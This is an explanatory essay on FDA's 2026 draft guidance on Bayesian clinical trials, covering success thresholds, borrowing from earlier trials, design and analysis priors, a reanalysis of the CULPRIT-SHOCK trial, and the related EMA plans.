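### Three ways to set a threshold

In January 2026 the agency published draft guidance, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It mainly covers trials that use a posterior to decide whether a drug works. The usual success criterion has the form:

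P(effect > a | data) > c

Here a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, often zero, and c is the probability we require.

One option is to choose c so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. The FDA thinks this may suit trials with flat priors, and trials that use Bayesian calculations mainly to run a complicated design, such as one that changes as results come in. With a flat prior and many patients, c is about 0.975, and the criterion is practically the same as an ordinary significance test.

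FDA also accepts a direct reading of the posterior if the prior accurately sums up what people knew before the trial. A posterior probability of benefit of 0.98 means there is a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective, and the company and the agency have to decide whether that is small enough in the circumstances. This approach can suit trials that draw on outside data. For example, the analysis of the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent a gut infection from coming back, included data from an earlier trial, and FDA approved the product in 2022.

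The FDA also allows companies to set the threshold by weighing the losses from wrong decisions, taking into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. A threshold of 0.975 minimises the expected loss if wrongly approving a drug is 39 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If it is only four times as bad, the best threshold is 0.8. This method makes the reason for a threshold explicit, but somebody has to put numbers on the losses. In 2000, Lee and Zelen knew of no clinical trial that had based its error rates on the losses from mistakes.

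### Borrowing from earlier trials

The FDA does not insist on controlling the type I error rate when a trial borrows outside data, because borrowing conflicts with controlling that rate. Suppose a drug improved a symptom score by 4 points in adults, with a standard error of 1, and a smaller trial in children will have a standard error of 2.

If we used the adult result as the prior for children, the posterior probability of benefit would be 0.9998 even if the children's trial found no improvement. FDA warns against this and recommends discounting the adult data, for example by giving each adult one-tenth the weight of each child. With that discount, the posterior probability of benefit is 0.75 if the children's trial finds no improvement. If it finds an improvement of 3.5 points, the probability is 0.984, compared with 0.960 from the children's data alone, so the adult data raise it above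 a threshold of 0.975.

But the adult data would also make a drug that does nothing for children more likely to pass, which raises the type I error rate to 6.4%. We could bring it back to 2.5% by raising the threshold to 0.990, but the children would then have to improve by at least 3.92 points, exactly what we would require if we ignored the adults. The statistician Annette Kopp-Schneider made the general point at a meeting of European regulators, EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), that under strict control of the type I error rate, borrowing does not in itself increase a trial's power.

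The FDA therefore advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a prior influences a trial. Borrowing assumes that the adult data are relevant, so the agency considers it inconsistent to judge the borrowing by what would happen if the drug had no effect. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) make a similar argument in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a comment in *JAMA*.

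This is only partly convincing, because the adult data may not apply to children, and an ineffective drug would then pass 6.4% of the time. The FDA itself asks companies to simulate trials in which the drug has no effect in the new population, and those simulations produce the same 6.4%.

FDA also notes that some methods borrow less from earlier data when the new data disagree with them. For instance, a company can mix a prior based on earlier trials with a flat one, and Bayes' theorem will shift weight to the flat prior if the new results look very different. This limits the influence of irrelevant data, but the company still has to choose the initial weight of each prior.

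### Design priors and analysis priors

To find out how often a Bayesian criterion would lead to wrong approvals, we need two priors, which may differ. We combine the *analysis prior* with the trial's data to get the posterior. The *design prior* describes how effective the drugs might really be. Before the trial, we simulate what could happen by drawing a true effect from the design prior, generating data from that effect, and analysing the data with the analysis prior.

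The distinction matters in the bag example. Suppose the analysis prior for bag A is 1/2 and we announce "A" whenever the posterior is above 0.9, which happens after four or five reds. If half of the bags really are type A, 5.5% of our announcements will be wrong. With the shelf of ten, 34% will be wrong, the same as for the significance test with the same cut-off.

Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026) prove in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* that if the two priors are the same, the probability of a wrong approval is at most 1 − c. This is because every passing trial has a posterior probability of no benefit below 1 − c, so the average over passing trials must also be below 1 − c.

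If the priors differ, this guarantee can fail. Suppose the analysis prior gives even odds that a drug works, but the real odds are 1 to 9. With a threshold of 0.975, the probability of a wrong approval can be as high as 18.8% under Yang and colleagues' formula, even if the analysis prior is right about how large the effects of effective and ineffective drugs tend to be.

Since nobody knows the right design prior, the FDA asks companies to try several, including pessimistic ones. Companies also use design priors to calculate *Bayesian power*, the probability that the trial will succeed, averaged over the effects the drug might have. Yang and colleagues warn that Bayesian power can mislead a regulator because it counts wrong approvals as successes.

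The biostatistician Frank Harrell welcomed the draft in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) and writes that FDA had never before proposed purely Bayesian operating characteristics. The agency's 2010 guidance on medical devices was at least a partial precedent, because, according to Yang and colleagues, it recognised a type I error rate averaged over a prior.

### The CULPRIT-SHOCK trial

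Yang and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with CULPRIT-SHOCK, a trial that enrolled 706 patients whose hearts were failing after a heart attack. Doctors treated either only the blocked artery that had caused the attack or all the badly narrowed arteries at once. A year later, 172 of 344 patients (50.0%) in the one-artery group had died, compared with 194 of 341 (56.9%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues introduce these figures as counts of death or kidney replacement therapy, but analyse them as deaths.

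With flat priors, the posterior probability that treating one artery saves more lives is 0.965, below the 0.975 threshold that keeps the type I error rate at 2.5%.

Yang and colleagues then took priors from an earlier registry, in which 66 of 124 patients died after treatment of one artery and 22 of 37 died after treatment of several. Using these as both design and analysis priors, they set the threshold at 0.8145 so that 2.5% of successes would be wrong. The posterior probability was 0.966, so the trial passed. But if the two procedures were equally good, a trial with this threshold would succeed 21.8% of the time.

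The registry barely changed the posterior, but it made a benefit fairly likely before the trial began, which lowered the threshold and changed the verdict. The next table keeps the analysis priors flat and varies only the design prior for patients with one artery treated. The probabilities of benefit before the trial follow from the error rates that Yang and colleagues report.

| Design prior | Probability of benefit before the trial | Threshold for 2.5% wrong successes | Type I error rate | Threshold for 1% wrong successes | Type I error rate |
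|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the registry | 0.74 | 0.772 | 22.1% | 0.909 | 9.5% |
| Neutral | 0.51 | 0.898 | 10.2% | 0.960 | 4.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0.28 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 0.983 | 1.7% |

The posterior of 0.965 passes every threshold except 0.983. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence for treating one artery is robust.

The evidence is fairly strong, but the 0.8145 threshold is hard to defend. A trial that only just passed it would leave about a 19% chance of no benefit. The average chance across successful trials stays at 2.5% because most of them would pass by a wide margin, but that doesn't reduce the risk for patients whose treatment only just passed. Even in CULPRIT-SHOCK, the posterior probability of no benefit with the registry priors is 3.4%, above the 2.5% target. Someone who reads the posterior directly and accepts at most a 2.5% risk would say that the trial failed.

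The registry had only 37 patients in one group, and they were not part of a randomised comparison, so the groups may have differed in other ways. FDA notes that borrowing from randomised comparisons usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions. Yang and colleagues also set their thresholds after the results were known, whereas FDA wants companies to set them in advance.

A doctor choosing between the two procedures may not need such a strict threshold. Each patient must have one or the other, so if survival is all that matters, the doctor should choose the one that is more likely to save lives. A posterior of 0.965 is then more than enough. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new drug may have good reason to demand more, because a wrong approval could expose many patients to side effects and costs without any benefit.

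### Who chooses the prior?

The most common worry about reading posteriors directly is that a company will choose a prior that favours its own drug. Gelman and colleagues share this concern and suggest that companies should state the prior clearly and that readers and reviewers should be able to assess its influence on the result. They add that the model of how the data arise needs as much scrutiny as the prior.

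*JAMA* also published a more sceptical comment by Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd. According to Andrew Gelman's blog post *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, they fear that Bayesian methods could lose some of the benefits of randomisation, make results depend on a company's own priors, and rely on assumptions that nobody can check.

Gelman rejects the objection about randomisation, because a Bayesian analysis relies on random assignment to justify its likelihood. He agrees that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior, but replies that priors are based on evidence too. He also agrees with the critics that companies should report results from a flat prior or a non-Bayesian analysis alongside their own analysis.

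His reply on randomisation works for the new trial's data. But the critics are right about priors that use registry data, because part of the evidence in the posterior then comes from patients who were not randomised.

A reader of the post saw the problem as a conflict of interest and asked why the regulator doesn't choose the prior itself. Gelman answered that letting companies choose is acceptable if they have to justify the choice, since they already choose the data model and the effect size used to plan the trial. The comparison is only partly fair, because too favourable a prior makes it easier for a company's drug to pass, whereas a company that plans its trial around too large an effect will probably enrol too few patients and miss a real benefit.

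To guard against this, FDA's draft recommends that companies decide how they will select earlier studies before searching for them, include discouraging evidence and explain what they left out. It also recommends showing how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. In some cases, it suggests deciding how to borrow from earlier trials before anyone has seen their results.

These safeguards make it harder to hide a favourable prior, but they can't always settle which prior is right. In the children's trial example, an improvement of 3.5 points passes with the discounted adult data and fails without them. Publishing both results would show that the decision depends on how far adults resemble children, which regulators would still have to judge. Earlier results can also be too optimistic even without dishonest selection, because companies tend to continue with drugs that did well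 in small trials, sometimes by luck. Gelman warns against centring a prior on a noisy past estimate.

Requiring a type I error rate of 2.5% avoids these arguments, but it sets the same threshold for a promising drug as for one in a field where almost every drug has failed. Gelman and colleagues also note that regulators already use informal judgment when they approve drugs. In their view, writing the prior down could make those decisions more consistent and easier to examine.

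### Draft rules in the United States and Europe

In the notice announcing its draft guidance, FDA (2026) asked for comments by 13 March. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that drug companies and industry groups wanted the agency to say explicitly that Bayesian methods can be used beyond children's medicines and rare diseases. The guidance was still a draft in June, and FDA had apparently not finalized it by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, and companies could propose other approaches.

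The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is at an earlier stage. Participants in its June 2025 workshop discussed a case in which FDA had accepted a Bayesian result and EMA had not, apparently because the two agencies differed in how much they trusted the prior information. In January 2026 EMA released its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper*, which mostly lists questions that its future advice should answer. These questions include how much weight prior information should carry compared with the trial's own data, what to do when borrowing prior information means losing control of the type I error rate, and which other error rates might be acceptable instead. EMA plans to publish a draft of that advice in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.
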